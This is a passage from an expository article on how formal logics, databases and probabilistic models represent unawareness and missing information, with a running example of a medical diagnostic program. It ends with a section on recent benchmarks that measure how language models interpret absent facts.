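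The weak point is that the model cannot distinguish between two sentences that are true in the same states, as the example of William III and nuclear war showed. A program that knows "it is raining or it is not raining" also counts as knowing "the program does not know that it is unaware of Lyme disease", since both are true in every state. Dekel and his coauthors called this assumption *event sufficiency*. Under it, a subject knows both or neither of two such sentences, and is unaware of both or neither. They also identified a second assumption, *real states*, under which the ordinary laws of logic hold in every state, so each state makes either a sentence or its negation true. The two best-known repairs each drop one of these assumptions, which blocks the use of necessitation at the end of the proof.

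### Awareness sets

The first repair is older than the theorem. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added to each state a set of sentences, the subject's awareness set. They then distinguished two kinds of knowledge:

- The subject *implicitly* knows φ (written Lφ) if φ is true in every state that its information does not rule out.
- It *explicitly* knows φ (written Kφ) if it implicitly knows φ and φ is in its awareness set: Kφ = Lφ ∧ Aφ.

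Suppose a patient's file contains laboratory results that occur only in Lyme disease. The patient has the disease in every state consistent with the file, so the program implicitly knows that she has it. But the awareness set contains no sentence about Lyme disease, so the program does not explicitly know it.

In this model, the sentence "the program does not know that it is unaware of Lyme disease" is still true in every state. But because the sentence mentions Lyme disease, it is not in the awareness set, and the program does not explicitly know it. Necessitation weakens to the rule that a subject knows a logical truth if it is aware of it. Negative introspection similarly weakens to ¬Kφ ∧ Aφ → K¬Kφ, if the subject's information divides the states into groups and the subject cannot tell apart states in the same group. When such a subject can state a question but does not know the answer,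 it knows that it does not know, so the tuberculosis problem never arises. This is unrealistic for most programs, but it separates the effect of a missing concept from that of an unfinished search.

An awareness set can contain any sentences the modeller chooses. It may contain "p and q" without containing "q and p", which Schipper suggests could represent someone who reads down a list of search results and stops early. Most work imposes two restrictions. A subject is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it, and its awareness set is the same in every state consistent with its information. The first restriction suits a program with a fixed vocabulary of symbols, but it also assumes that a program able to handle each symbol can handle any combination of them, however long.

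Schipper objects mainly to implicit knowledge, which he compares to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Some authors interpret implicit knowledge as what the subject would know if it became aware, but Schipper replies that becoming aware might change the subject's state of mind and hence what it knows. This objection is strong for people but weaker for software, because a new version of the diagnostic program with Lyme disease on its list can run on exactly the same patient file. The phrase "what the old program would have concluded with one more symbol" therefore has a fairly clear meaning.

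### A lattice of state spaces

In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper built a model based on how a new concept splits old states in two. The model has a separate state space for each vocabulary, and maps called projections from richer spaces to poorer ones. A projection removes from a state whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express, so the two states that differ only on Lyme disease project to the same state in the 40-disease space.

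The spaces form a lattice, which means that any collection of them has a smallest space that covers all their vocabularies and a largest space that lies within each of them. An event consists of states in one space, its base space, and all the matching states in richer spaces. States in the 40-disease space don't specify whether the patient has Lyme disease, so neither the event "The patient has Lyme disease" nor its negation contains any of them, and the real-states assumption fails.

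In each state, the subject considers a set of states possible. These must all lie in one space, either that of the actual state or a poorer one. The subject knows an event if it holds in all the states it considers possible, and is aware of an event if the space containing those states has the vocabulary to express it. When a patient has Lyme disease, the actual state is in the 41-disease space, but the program considers possible only states in the 40-disease space. This one set of possible states determines both what the program knows and what it is aware of, without a list of sentences.

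This model satisfies all four conditions in the table, with Ω now the union of all the spaces. The proof fails here because the model has a separate empty event for each vocabulary. KU introspection makes K(U(E)) the empty event in the vocabulary of E, and its negation is the set of all states that can express E, which we can call Ω<sub>E</sub>. This set is usually smaller than Ω, and the program knows Ω<sub>E</sub> only if it is aware of E. The proof therefore ends with ¬K(Ω<sub>E</sub>), which is U(E), so it shows only that U(E) implies itself. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, describes models of this type as relaxing necessitation. They do relax it for Ω<sub>E</sub>, the event that the proof needs, but necessitation still holds for Ω.

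Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that the lattice and the restricted awareness sets can describe exactly the same facts about explicit knowledge and awareness. A system's builder can therefore choose between them on practical grounds. Awareness sets fit a program that stores sentences, and the lattice is often easier to use when several parties reason about one another.

### Speculative trade

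A standard example has two parties, the owner of a firm and a potential buyer. A share is worth $100. A lawsuit would lower its value by $20, and an innovation would raise it by $20. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, and the buyer only of the possible innovation. Neither knows whether the event he or she has in mind will happen, but each knows that the other is unaware of it.

The lattice has four spaces. If each combination of lawsuit and innovation has probability 1/4, the expected values are as follows.

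| Vocabulary of the space | Value of a share in each state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | $120, $100, $100, $80 | $100 |
| Lawsuit only | $100, $80 | $90 |
| Innovation only | $120, $100 | $110 |
| Neither | $100 | $100 |

Whatever the actual state, the owner considers both states of the lawsuit space possible and values a share at $90. The buyer values it at $110. If she offers $100, both strictly prefer to trade, and neither finds the other's willingness suspicious. The owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, and he has not thought of the innovation himself, so he wrongly assumes that she reasons in the poorest space, where a share is worth exactly $100 and she is indifferent. The buyer wrongly assumes the same about him.

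In standard models without unawareness, two parties who start from the same probabilities and differ only in their information cannot both strictly prefer to trade if each is certain that both are willing, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a result of this kind in 1982. Differences in awareness, unlike differences in information, can lead both parties to strictly prefer trading under these conditions.

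The effect disappears if trading has any cost. Suppose the buyer must pay a tax of $1 a share. In the owner's model, she would then pay $101 for a share she values at $100, so he cannot expect her to buy. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved more generally that, if the parties share a suitable prior, they cannot both be certain that each *strictly* prefers to trade, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on at every level. Models that allow unawareness therefore still rule out some behaviour.

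If the buyer offered to pay the tax anyway, a sensible owner might suspect that she had thought of something he had not. But nothing in the states he considers possible corresponds to this suspicion. The lattice lets him represent accurately what the buyer lacks, but not that he lacks something himself.

### Knowing that something is missing

A family doctor who has never heard of a certain disease cannot know that she is unaware of that disease. She may still refer a patient to a specialist because she believes the specialist has heard of diseases that she has not. Halpern and Rêgo used this example in 2009 to distinguish knowing that one is unaware of a particular E, which KU introspection rules out, from knowing that one is unaware of *something*, which it allows.

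A system can express that it lacks some concept if Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures are extended with variables that stand for sentences and quantifiers over those variables. The formula ∃x¬Ax then means "there is a sentence of which the subject is unaware". This formula contains no atomic sentences, so under the usual restriction every subject is aware of it. A subject knows the formula if it is true in every state compatible with the subject's information. To know a particular instance, such as ¬A("the patient has Lyme disease"), the subject would have to be aware of Lyme disease, which would make the instance false. A program with names for 40 diseases can therefore know that its vocabulary is incomplete without being able to give an example.

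The variables range only over quantifier-free sentences, so ∃x¬Ax cannot be an instance of itself. As a result, a subject that is unaware of every quantifier-free sentence knows that it is unaware of them, because the sentence stating this fact has a quantifier. The restriction also means that the formula does not cover quantified sentences that the subject might be missing.

In the 2009 version, a subject cannot be unsure whether its awareness is complete, which is a serious defect. All states have the same language, and the subject has the same awareness set in every state it considers possible. If "Lyme disease" is missing from the set in one of those states, it is missing in all of them. Since the term belongs to the language of every state, ∃x¬Ax is then true in all of them, and the subject knows that something is missing. If nothing is missing, it knows that too. Yet someone who has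 compiled a list of 40 diseases will usually suspect that it is incomplete without being certain.

Halpern and Rêgo removed the defect in 2013 by letting the language vary between states. The program's awareness set must still be the same in every state it cannot rule out, and each of those states' languages must contain that set. Suppose the program cannot rule out two states, s and t. The language of s has names for the 40 diseases on the list, and the language of t has one additional name. In both states the program is aware of only the 40. Its awareness is complete in s and incomplete in t, so it does not know whether its list is complete. The extra name only has to belong to the language of t and be absent from the awareness set. It needs no medical content, so a modeller can use a dummy symbol to represent a disease that nobody has described.

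A simpler alternative uses constants instead of quantifiers. In 2007, Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina proposed adding one constant for "this subject is aware of everything" and others for "this subject is aware of everything that another subject is aware of". Their version also prevented a subject from being unsure about its own awareness, which Walker corrected in 2014. Constants cannot express detailed claims about what is missing or who else is aware of it, but one could well be enough for a program that only has to record whether its list may be incomplete.

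Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung (2011) quantify over objects instead of sentences. This suits the formula ∃x(Disease(x) ∧ ¬Listed(x)), whose variable has to range beyond the 40 listed diseases. Their model separates the objects that exist in a state from the objects the subject is aware of. The subject is aware of a formula if it is aware of every object that the formula's free variables refer to, where a free variable is one that no quantifier governs. "There is a disease that is not on the list" has no free variables, so every subject is aware of it. In "x is a disease that is not on the list", x is free. If x refers to Lyme disease, the program is not aware of this formula, because it is not aware of Lyme disease.

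Their model covers missing objects but not missing properties. It can describe a program whose list omits psittacosis, but not one whose inputs omit contact with birds, because contact with birds is a property that a patient may have. Giacomo Sillari's logic (2008) allows for both by giving each subject its own set of objects and its own interpretation of the predicates.

Board and Chung also prove that subjects they call "paranoid", who always consider it possible that there is something of which they are unaware, do not engage in speculative trade. A paranoid owner has no concept of the innovation but still has a reason to hesitate over the buyer's offer. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that experience should lead people to this attitude, since they have so often come across things they had not considered. The general suspicion that he is unaware of something is of some use to the owner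 here, because he can refuse to trade and lose little.

Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, an unfinished draft, does the same for the lattice, using only events. He assigns to each state a *domain of discourse*, a set of events that includes everything the state's vocabulary can express and possibly more. For example, a German who hears an Inuit speaker use an unfamiliar word for a kind of snow cannot tell in which situations the statement would be true, but can tell that it is about something. Quantifiers range over the domain of discourse, so they can include events that the subject cannot describe. Schipper shows that in this model K(U(E)) is still empty for each event E, but K(∃x U(x)), the event that the subject knows there might be something it is unaware of, can be nonempty. A subject can also know that a particular colleague is aware of something that it is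 not, which is what the family doctor needs to know to choose a specialist.

### Objections to the theorem

All these repairs add structure to an ordinary state space. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem gives no reason to do so, because it requires the four conditions to hold in every state. A model contains *real* states, which represent the situations it is meant to describe, and may contain others whose only role is to specify what the subject knows. For example, to model someone who does not know how a coin landed, we need a state in which it landed tails, even if we only want to describe a situation in which it landed heads. Dekel and his coauthors themselves proposed models in which the law of excluded middle can fail in such *subjective* states. Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the conditions on awareness could not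 fail there too.

They also argue that KU introspection must fail in some state. By AU reflection and plausibility, a subject that is unaware of E does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. The usual way to represent that a subject does not know a sentence is to include a state that the subject cannot rule out and in which the sentence is false. Here, that is a state in which the subject *does* know that it is unaware of E, so KU introspection fails there.

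A small model shows that the conditions are then consistent with unawareness. It has three states, α, ω₁ and ω₂, of which only α is real. In α the subject can rule out no state, while in ω₁ and ω₂ it can rule out the other two. In α and ω₁ it is unaware of exactly the events that contain ω₁ but not ω₂. In ω₂ it is aware of every event. All four conditions hold in α, where the subject is unaware of, for example, the event {α, ω₁}. In ω₁ it is also unaware of this event but knows that it is unaware of it, so KU introspection fails there, as the argument requires.

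The argument shows that the theorem alone does not rule out ordinary state spaces. The resulting models may still be unattractive, because they explain a subject's ignorance using a state in which the subject knows something that, according to KU introspection, nobody could know. Fritz and Lederman answer that such a state needs no interpretation beyond its role in specifying what the subject knows in the real states.

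They then prove a different impossibility theorem, whose conditions need to hold only in a single state. The theorem assumes that a subject aware of ¬E is aware of E, and that a subject aware of "E and F" is aware of both. If the subject is aware of any event E, it is aware of Ω, because E is the same event as "E and Ω". It is then also aware of the empty event ∅, because Ω is the negation of ∅. But ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F" for every F, so the subject is aware of every F. Ordinary state spaces can therefore represent unawareness only if a subject can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of both its parts.

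Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, argues that it is quite reasonable for someone to be aware of a conjunction of events without being aware of each one, because an event, unlike a sentence, does not come divided into parts. The same claim about sentences sounds absurd, since a program that can store "fever and Lyme disease" must have a symbol for Lyme disease. In game theory, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so "they will play a Nash equilibrium" describes the same event as "they will play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium", yet someone can understand the first sentence without having heard of correlated equilibria. Fritz and Lederman similarly distinguish failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts for it and being unable to process it, and argue that some important kinds of awareness do not carry over from a conjunction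 to its parts.

Holliday's own model uses partial states, which leave some questions unsettled and which other states refine. His simplest example is Dr Watson, who knows that the dog barks if he hears it, but does not think about barking if he hears nothing. State *m* leaves open whether the dog barks, and two states refine it, one in which the dog barks and one in which it does not. In the state where the dog does not bark, Watson is aware only of *m*. A subject is aware of an event if, for every possibility it is aware of, it is also aware of the least detailed refinements in which the event holds and those in which it fails. Watson is not aware of either refinement of *m*, so he is unaware of barking, and he is also unaware that he is unaware of it.

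Plausibility fails here. Let F be the event that Watson is unaware of the barking. He does not know F in any state, because F holds only in the silent state, where he is unaware of it. "Watson does not know F" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω, and everyone knows Ω. So Watson is unaware of F but knows that he does not know F. Holliday regards this as harmless, since knowing Ω requires only understanding some trivial truth such as "it is raining or it is not raining". He therefore weakens the second half of plausibility so that it applies only when "the subject does not know F" is not Ω, and shows that this weaker condition is consistent with the other three and with unawareness.

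Holliday's model also avoids the mistake about the malaria patient that results from Modica and Rustichini's definition, which the lattice model shares. It represents awareness separately from knowledge and belief, so a subject can be aware of an event and confidently wrong about it. In one of Holliday's examples, an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, partly because he is unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud the firm is committing. The malaria case may be similar. The program has the concept of malaria but perhaps no concept of a mosquito travelling by plane, and lacking that concept could be why it is so confident in its error.

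Holliday also proves that, in his setting, awareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief. He gives two models in which the subject knows and believes exactly the same events but is aware of everything in one and of almost nothing in the other. This suggests that a record of what a program knows and believes may not show which concepts it lacks.

Rathke keeps a single state space and changes necessitation instead. In a state of unawareness, the subject considers no state possible, and Rathke redefines knowledge so that such a subject knows nothing. This removes the contradiction, but the subject is then unaware of *every* event, including Ω. A program that lacks only the concept of Lyme disease would know nothing about measles either. Rathke's model allows unawareness of particular events in other states, but AU reflection fails for that kind of unawareness.

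### Who holds the full model

Showing the buyer a diagram of the awareness sets in the trade example would tell her about the lawsuit. As Schipper points out, such a structure describes the parties from an outside analyst's viewpoint, and they could not use it to reason about themselves. The lattice is better in this respect because it contains each party's own model. The owner's model consists of the lawsuit space and the poorest space, so he could use these two without learning anything new. The complete lattice still describes the parties from the analyst's viewpoint.

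For the diagnostic program, the analysts are its developers. If they can write down a state in which the patient has Lyme disease, they can also add Lyme disease to the list, so a full model of that gap is of little use to them. Such a model is more useful when one party has a larger vocabulary than another. A hospital's program could use a lattice to track which diseases the simpler programs in local clinics cannot represent, and decide which of their negative results to check. The clinics' programs could hold only their own parts of the lattice, plus a general statement that something may be missing.

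In Schipper's treatment of quantified events, the domain of discourse in the richest space of the lattice contains exactly the events that the analyst has included. "There is something of which the program is unaware" is therefore true in a state of that space only if the program is unaware of some particular event in the analyst's model. The program cannot name that event, but the analyst can, if only as "disease 41". Anything that the analyst has not thought of is outside the lattice, so the quantifiers do not range over it.

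## Choosing between closed-world and open-world assumptions

Even a system with all the concepts it needs will lack some facts, and its designers have to decide what it should conclude when one is missing. Suppose a diagnostic program is considering amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a patient with pneumonia. Her file lists hay fever but doesn't mention a penicillin allergy. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the program treats anything the file neither states nor implies as false, so it concludes that she has no such allergy. Under the *open-world assumption*, it leaves the question undetermined until someone supplies more information.

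### Treating absence as "no"

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gave the closed-world assumption its standard form. A ground atom is a predicate applied to named things, such as "this patient is allergic to penicillin". The assumption adds the negation of every ground atom that the database does not prove, and the answer to a query is whatever follows from the enlarged database.

The closed-world assumption is attractive because people only have to record the facts that are true. A hospital with 10,000 patients and 1,000 drugs has 10 million possible allergy facts, nearly all of them false, and nobody wants to enter the false ones. The program doesn't have to write them out either. To find the patients without a penicillin allergy, it removes those with a recorded penicillin allergy from the list of all patients.

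Reiter acknowledges that making the closed-world assumption means presuming that "there are no gaps in our knowledge". The enlarged database contains every ground atom or its negation, so it leaves no question about a ground atom open. A closed-world database therefore has no known unknowns, and any gap in it is an unknown unknown. For example, a nurse who asks about allergies and hears "none" leaves the same file as a nurse who forgets to ask, and the program gives the same answer for both.

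The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. Suppose the patient reacted badly after taking both penicillin and a sulfa drug, and her doctor records that she is allergic to one or the other. Neither allergy follows from the database, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the doctor's entry. Reiter proves that this cannot happen in a consistent *Horn* database, where each statement contains at most one unnegated atom. Plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" meet this condition, but "A or B" does not, so the guarantee doesn't cover databases that record this kind of doubt.

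A program can apply Reiter's closed-world assumption only if it can tell that no proof exists. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule that infers "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog uses this kind of negation. The rule is weaker than Reiter's assumption because a search may never end. If the only rule about P is "if P, then P", P has no proof and Reiter's assumption makes it false, but the search loops forever and Clark's rule never infers "not P".

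Clark justified negation as failure by showing that all its conclusions follow from the *completed* database, in which "if" becomes "if and only if". For example, "she is allergic if the file records a reaction to amoxicillin" becomes "she is allergic if and only if the file records a reaction to amoxicillin". A doctor who reads the second version can see the program's assumption and will probably reject it.

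### Treating absence as an open question

Description logics, a family of logics for defining concepts and reasoning about their instances, make the open-world assumption. So does the web ontology language OWL, which builds on them. A reasoner for such a language answers "yes" if a statement holds in every possible world compatible with the file and "no" if it fails in all of them. The patient is allergic in some of these worlds and not in others, so the answer is undetermined.

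| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Is she allergic to penicillin? | No | Undetermined |
| "If she has pneumonia and no penicillin allergy, give amoxicillin" | The rule applies | The rule does not apply until someone records that she has no allergy |
| Cost if she is allergic | She gets a dangerous drug without a warning | A few questions |
| Cost if she is not allergic | None | A delay, or a less suitable antibiotic |
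| Effect of a later allergy entry | The program withdraws its conclusion | The program gains a conclusion |

An open-world reasoner can also infer that something unnamed exists. If an OWL ontology contains the rule that every inpatient has a responsible doctor, and no doctor is listed in an inpatient's file, the reasoner infers that the patient has one but cannot identify the doctor. This is a general gap in the sense used earlier. A closed-world check would report the missing name as an error, which is more useful to whoever has to correct the file.

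Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) that a knowledge base of purely positive statements can never answer "no" under the open-world assumption. If someone asks for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, it has to return an empty list, because it might be missing a record of US citizenship for any of them. A clinic that asked which patients can safely take penicillin would likewise get no names unless its staff had recorded which patients have no allergy to it.

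The closed-world assumption is safest where recording a fact helps make it true. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of students, who become students by completing a formal registration. Allergies exist whether or not anyone has written them down, so an allergy list needs some other guarantee before its gaps can count as negative answers. The choice also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A library can reasonably conclude that a book is on the shelf if the catalogue shows no loan, since a reader who goes to look will soon discover any error.

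### Declaring completeness piece by piece

A hospital can treat some of its data as closed and the rest as open. If a nurse has gone through the allergy list with the patient on admission, the program can treat that list as closed and leave the rest of the file open. Amihai Motro's *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (1989) distinguishes validity (everything in the database is true) from completeness (everything true that belongs in the database is there). The nurse's check should establish both for the allergy list. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues call a database "locally closed" if it comes with a collection of assumptions that particular parts of it are complete.

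*Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) studies how a declaration about one table affects queries that combine several tables. According to Levy's 1999 patent, an answer is complete if inserting further entries in the database could not change it. Suppose staff have checked the allergy lists of everyone on one ward, but not those of outpatients. New entries for outpatients cannot change the number of people on the ward with a penicillin allergy, so that count is complete. They could change the count for the whole hospital, so a program should present that count as a minimum. *Incomplete Databases* (2012) describes a school administration whose IT department wanted to know whether the central database could fully answer a given query and, if not, which data were missing.

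Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparison with an ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement in the domain. A real knowledge base is complete for a pattern, such as "this patient is allergic to *anything*", if it returns the same statements for that pattern as the ideal one would. They also describe *cardinality assertions*, which give the number of statements the ideal knowledge base would return. In their example, Marie Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, or about 5.4 per cent. The system can then represent that 35 awards are missing without identifying any of them.

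Large knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, have too many patterns to check by hand. Many systems therefore use a default called the *partial completeness assumption*. If a graph lists at least one value of a property for a subject, the list is assumed to be complete, while a property with no values stays open. This is one version of a *partial closed-world assumption*, which closes some parts of a knowledge base and leaves others open. For allergies, an empty list would stay open, which is sensible because it may mean that nobody asked. But a single entry for latex would close the list and rule out a penicillin allergy, even if the nurse had asked only about gloves.

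Programs can also try to predict where a knowledge base is complete, using signs such as whether the number of entries has stopped changing. Razniewski and colleagues report that a combination of such signs scored 90 to 100 per cent on nine of the ten properties tested, using a measure that penalises both missed and false claims of completeness. The exception was marriage, where it remained hard to predict whether someone had had more spouses than the knowledge base listed.

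A completeness statement is itself a claim about the world that the database cannot check from its own contents. It may be false from the start, or it may become outdated, as when a patient checked on admission develops a rash on her fourth day in hospital. A false completeness statement makes the database answer "no" where it would otherwise have answered "unknown", so whoever enters one should also record its date and scope.

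### Whether language models respect these declarations

Language models now answer questions from records of this kind, and two benchmarks from 2026 test whether they treat missing information correctly. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents the same facts and rules under an open world, a closed world and a locally closed world. In one example, a software service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the record contains nothing about approval. The correct answer is "unknown" or "false" depending on the stated assumption. The assumption changes the answer in 192 of the benchmark's 320 scenarios.

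DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6 per cent of all the questions correctly, but was right under all three assumptions in only 77.4 per cent of those 192 scenarios. Llama 4 Scout's figures were 71.2 and 18.2 per cent. The average can be misleading because a rule that always reads absence in the same way can score 70 per cent without using the stated assumption. In the locally closed version, DeepSeek V4 Pro left every open predicate open, but correctly answered "false" for only 62 per cent of the closed ones. When the task was to approve, deny or ask for more information, it asked for more information in 22 per cent of the cases where the complete record already justified a denial. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes on these tasks, so the questions seem clear. However, Belardinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the questions from templates and stated the assumption outright.

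Real documents seldom state so plainly what they cover. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer coverage. Under its definition, absence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope that contains everything the question covers. Without special instructions, three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered "no" in 37, 76 and 41 per cent of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Results were worst when only the type of source indicated whether it was complete. Across the main prompts, the models recognised complete sources at least 82 per cent of the time, but incomplete ones at most 28 per cent.

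The researchers also used public drug labels. A condition missing from one complete subsection of a label's warnings may still appear elsewhere in the warnings section. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, all three models answered "unknown" for every such subsection. The same prompt worked less well on partial lists of conference papers, where Qwen answered "unknown" 67 per cent of the time, Haiku 28 per cent and Gemma 3 per cent. Telling a model to abstain when in doubt mostly replaced one error with another. Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27 to 13 per cent, but its unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 13 to 31 per cent.

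The stronger models in ClosureBench mostly erred towards "unknown", while those tested by Min and colleagues more often erred towards "no". This may be because ClosureBench names the complete predicates, while Min and colleagues' benchmark often leaves the model to infer them, although the two benchmarks were also run on different models. Developers of a clinical assistant would do well to store the scope of each list as data and let ordinary code decide whether an item's absence from the list counts as a "no".

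Other recent systems fill a gap in the knowledge graph instead of marking it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reviews systems that search external text or use a language model's own proposals when the graph falls short, and recommends keeping these sources distinguishable after their conclusions are stored as facts. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why that matters. Its test deletes known facts from a graph and counts a proposed replacement as correct if it matches the deleted fact. Correctness in this sense turns out to be a poor guide to whether a replacement has evidence that someone can check. For example, a model may correctly guess that the patient has no allergy without any supporting document, and the stored guess will look exactly like a nurse's finding.

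### Knowing that a record is all there is

A completeness statement about allergies lets the program answer "no" when an allergy is not listed. Sometimes the program should conclude only that it does not know. In Fine's two-world example, the program could not conclude that it was ignorant, because it did not know that its list of what it knew was complete. A system can be told that the list contains everything it knows without being told that the list contains everything true about the patient.

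Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic (1985) describes an ideal reasoner that can inspect all its own beliefs. The formula Bφ means "the reasoner believes φ". The reasoner's beliefs must be exactly what follows from its premises together with Bφ for every φ it believes and ¬Bφ for every φ it does not. Suppose h means "she has hay fever" and p means "she is allergic to penicillin". If h is the only premise, the reasoner believes h, ¬Bp and ¬B¬p, so it represents the allergy as a known unknown.

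Suppose the system also has the premise p → Bp, meaning that if she were allergic, the system would believe it. Since the system does not believe p, it concludes ¬p. Moore's example is someone who concludes that he has no older brother because he would have known about one. The added premise is in effect a completeness statement for a single question. Without it, the system can conclude from the absence of p only that it does not know whether she is allergic.

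The definition gives awkward results for some premises. If the only premise is Bp → p, two sets of beliefs are acceptable, and in one of them the system believes that the patient is allergic merely because it believes it. If the only premise is ¬Bp → p, no set is acceptable.

In 1990 Hector Levesque added the missing assumption to the language with an operator O, where Oφ means "φ is all I know". Bφ means that φ is true in every world the system considers possible. Oφ means this and also that the system considers possible every world where φ is true, so it has no further information. If φ and ψ do not mention belief, and ψ does not follow from φ, then Oφ implies ¬Bψ. Bφ alone never implies this, because a system that believes φ may also believe ψ. Levesque's operator also reproduces Moore's acceptable sets of beliefs.

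The doctor's entry "penicillin or a sulfa drug" broke the closed-world assumption but causes no trouble here. If the entry is all the system knows, it believes that the patient has one of the allergies and that it does not know which. If all it knows is that she is allergic to *some* drug, it believes ∃x(Allergic(x) ∧ ¬B Allergic(x)), or "there is a drug she is allergic to, and I do not know that she is allergic to it". The system can therefore represent that it is missing a fact without identifying which one, as long as its vocabulary can express that fact.

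This ability comes from outside φ, because φ does not imply that φ is all there is. Someone has to supply the O and replace it whenever new information arrives. Drawing the conclusions also requires showing that ψ does not follow from φ, and for first-order logic in general, no algorithm can identify every sentence that does not follow.

Another approach makes "unknown" a truth value. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) proposes a logic for robots that has four truth values (true, false, unknown and inconsistent) and in which every ground atom starts as unknown. This makes ignorance easy to store, but the logic also labels some statements unknown when they must be true. If "she is allergic" is unknown, so is "she is allergic or she is not", even though the second statement is true whether or not she is allergic.

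### Unlisted objects and unlisted facts

None of these methods indicates how likely a missing fact is. Ordinary probabilistic databases do not either, because they assign probabilities only to the facts they list. *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) explains that a query in effect assigns every other fact probability 0, and so still makes the closed-world assumption.

*Open-universe models* allow for objects that nobody has listed. In 2005 Brian Milch and colleagues introduced BLOG (Bayesian logic), a language in which the number of objects can be uncertain. Suppose unidentified carriers are spreading an infection through a ward. The model gives probability 1/2 to one carrier and 1/2 to two. Each carrier has strain A or strain B with equal probability, and each patient caught the infection from a carrier chosen at random. Two patients turn out to have strain A.

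With one carrier, the probability of this result is 1/2. With two, it is 1/2 if the patients share a carrier and 1/4 if they don't. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/8. The probability of a single carrier therefore rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/8) = 4/7, or about 0.57. If the patients had had different strains, the model would have concluded that there were two carriers, even though it had no name for either.

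In the open-world probabilistic databases of İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck (2016), each unlisted fact can have any probability from 0 to a set cap, λ. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains that each way of filling in these probabilities is a "completion" of the database, and that a query returns the interval between the lowest and highest probabilities that any completion gives.

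Suppose the patient's file contains nothing about 20 particular drugs, the cap is 0.05, and the possible allergies are independent. The lowest probability that she is allergic to at least one of the drugs comes from setting all 20 probabilities to 0, and is 0. The highest comes from setting them all to 0.05:

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>20</sup> = 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

An ordinary probabilistic database would return 0. The interval from 0 to 0.64 better reflects the missing information, but it is little help to a doctor, and with 100 drugs its upper limit would rise to 0.994. The 2019 paper therefore adds constraints on the open world. If the hospital knew, for instance, that the 20 probabilities averaged at most 0.01, the upper limit would fall to about 0.19, reached by setting four of them to 0.05 and the rest to 0.

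Someone also has to choose the cap. Tools that extract facts from the web discard those whose probability falls below a threshold, so that threshold is a natural choice. An allergy list has no such threshold, so the hospital would have to estimate a cap from other patients.

The number of unlisted facts may even be infinite. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) gives a small table that links the letters A, B and C to numbers, then extends it to allow any natural number and a fourth letter, D, which appears in none of the original rows. The probability of an unlisted link shrinks rapidly as the number grows, so the sum of the probabilities is finite. If the sum were infinite and the facts were independent, infinitely many of them would be true with probability 1.

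### What an open world leaves out

All these models leave the truth of certain statements undetermined, but their designers fix in advance which statements can be expressed. The 20 unlisted facts all use the predicate "allergic to", and the ward model can add carriers because its author declared that carriers exist. An open-world program with no predicate for contact with birds can't express a statement about such contact, so it can't mark one as undetermined. Representing a missing concept like this calls for the models of unawareness in the previous section.

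"Open world" can also describe an environment whose future need not resemble its past. The term has roughly this meaning in much work on open-set recognition and in the claim that hallucination is inevitable in an open world. The two meanings are independent. A hospital can store its allergy lists under the open-world assumption and still rely on a classifier that works only if next year's patients resemble this year's.

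## Reserving probability for hypotheses that nobody has stated

An open-world database can leave a statement undetermined, but the diagnostic program has to divide a total probability of 1 among its 40 diseases. Nothing remains for a forty-first disease, so the program in effect gives it probability 0. Evidence cannot raise that figure, because the program revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

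P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of E if H is true, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of H given E. If the prior is 0, the posterior is also 0, however well H fits the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, cite the statistician Dennis Lindley's rule that only logical truths should have a prior of 1 and only logical falsehoods a prior of 0. The program breaks this rule because it gives a prior of 1 to "the patient has one of these 40 diseases", which is not a logical truth.

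### Growing confidence in the closest wrong answer

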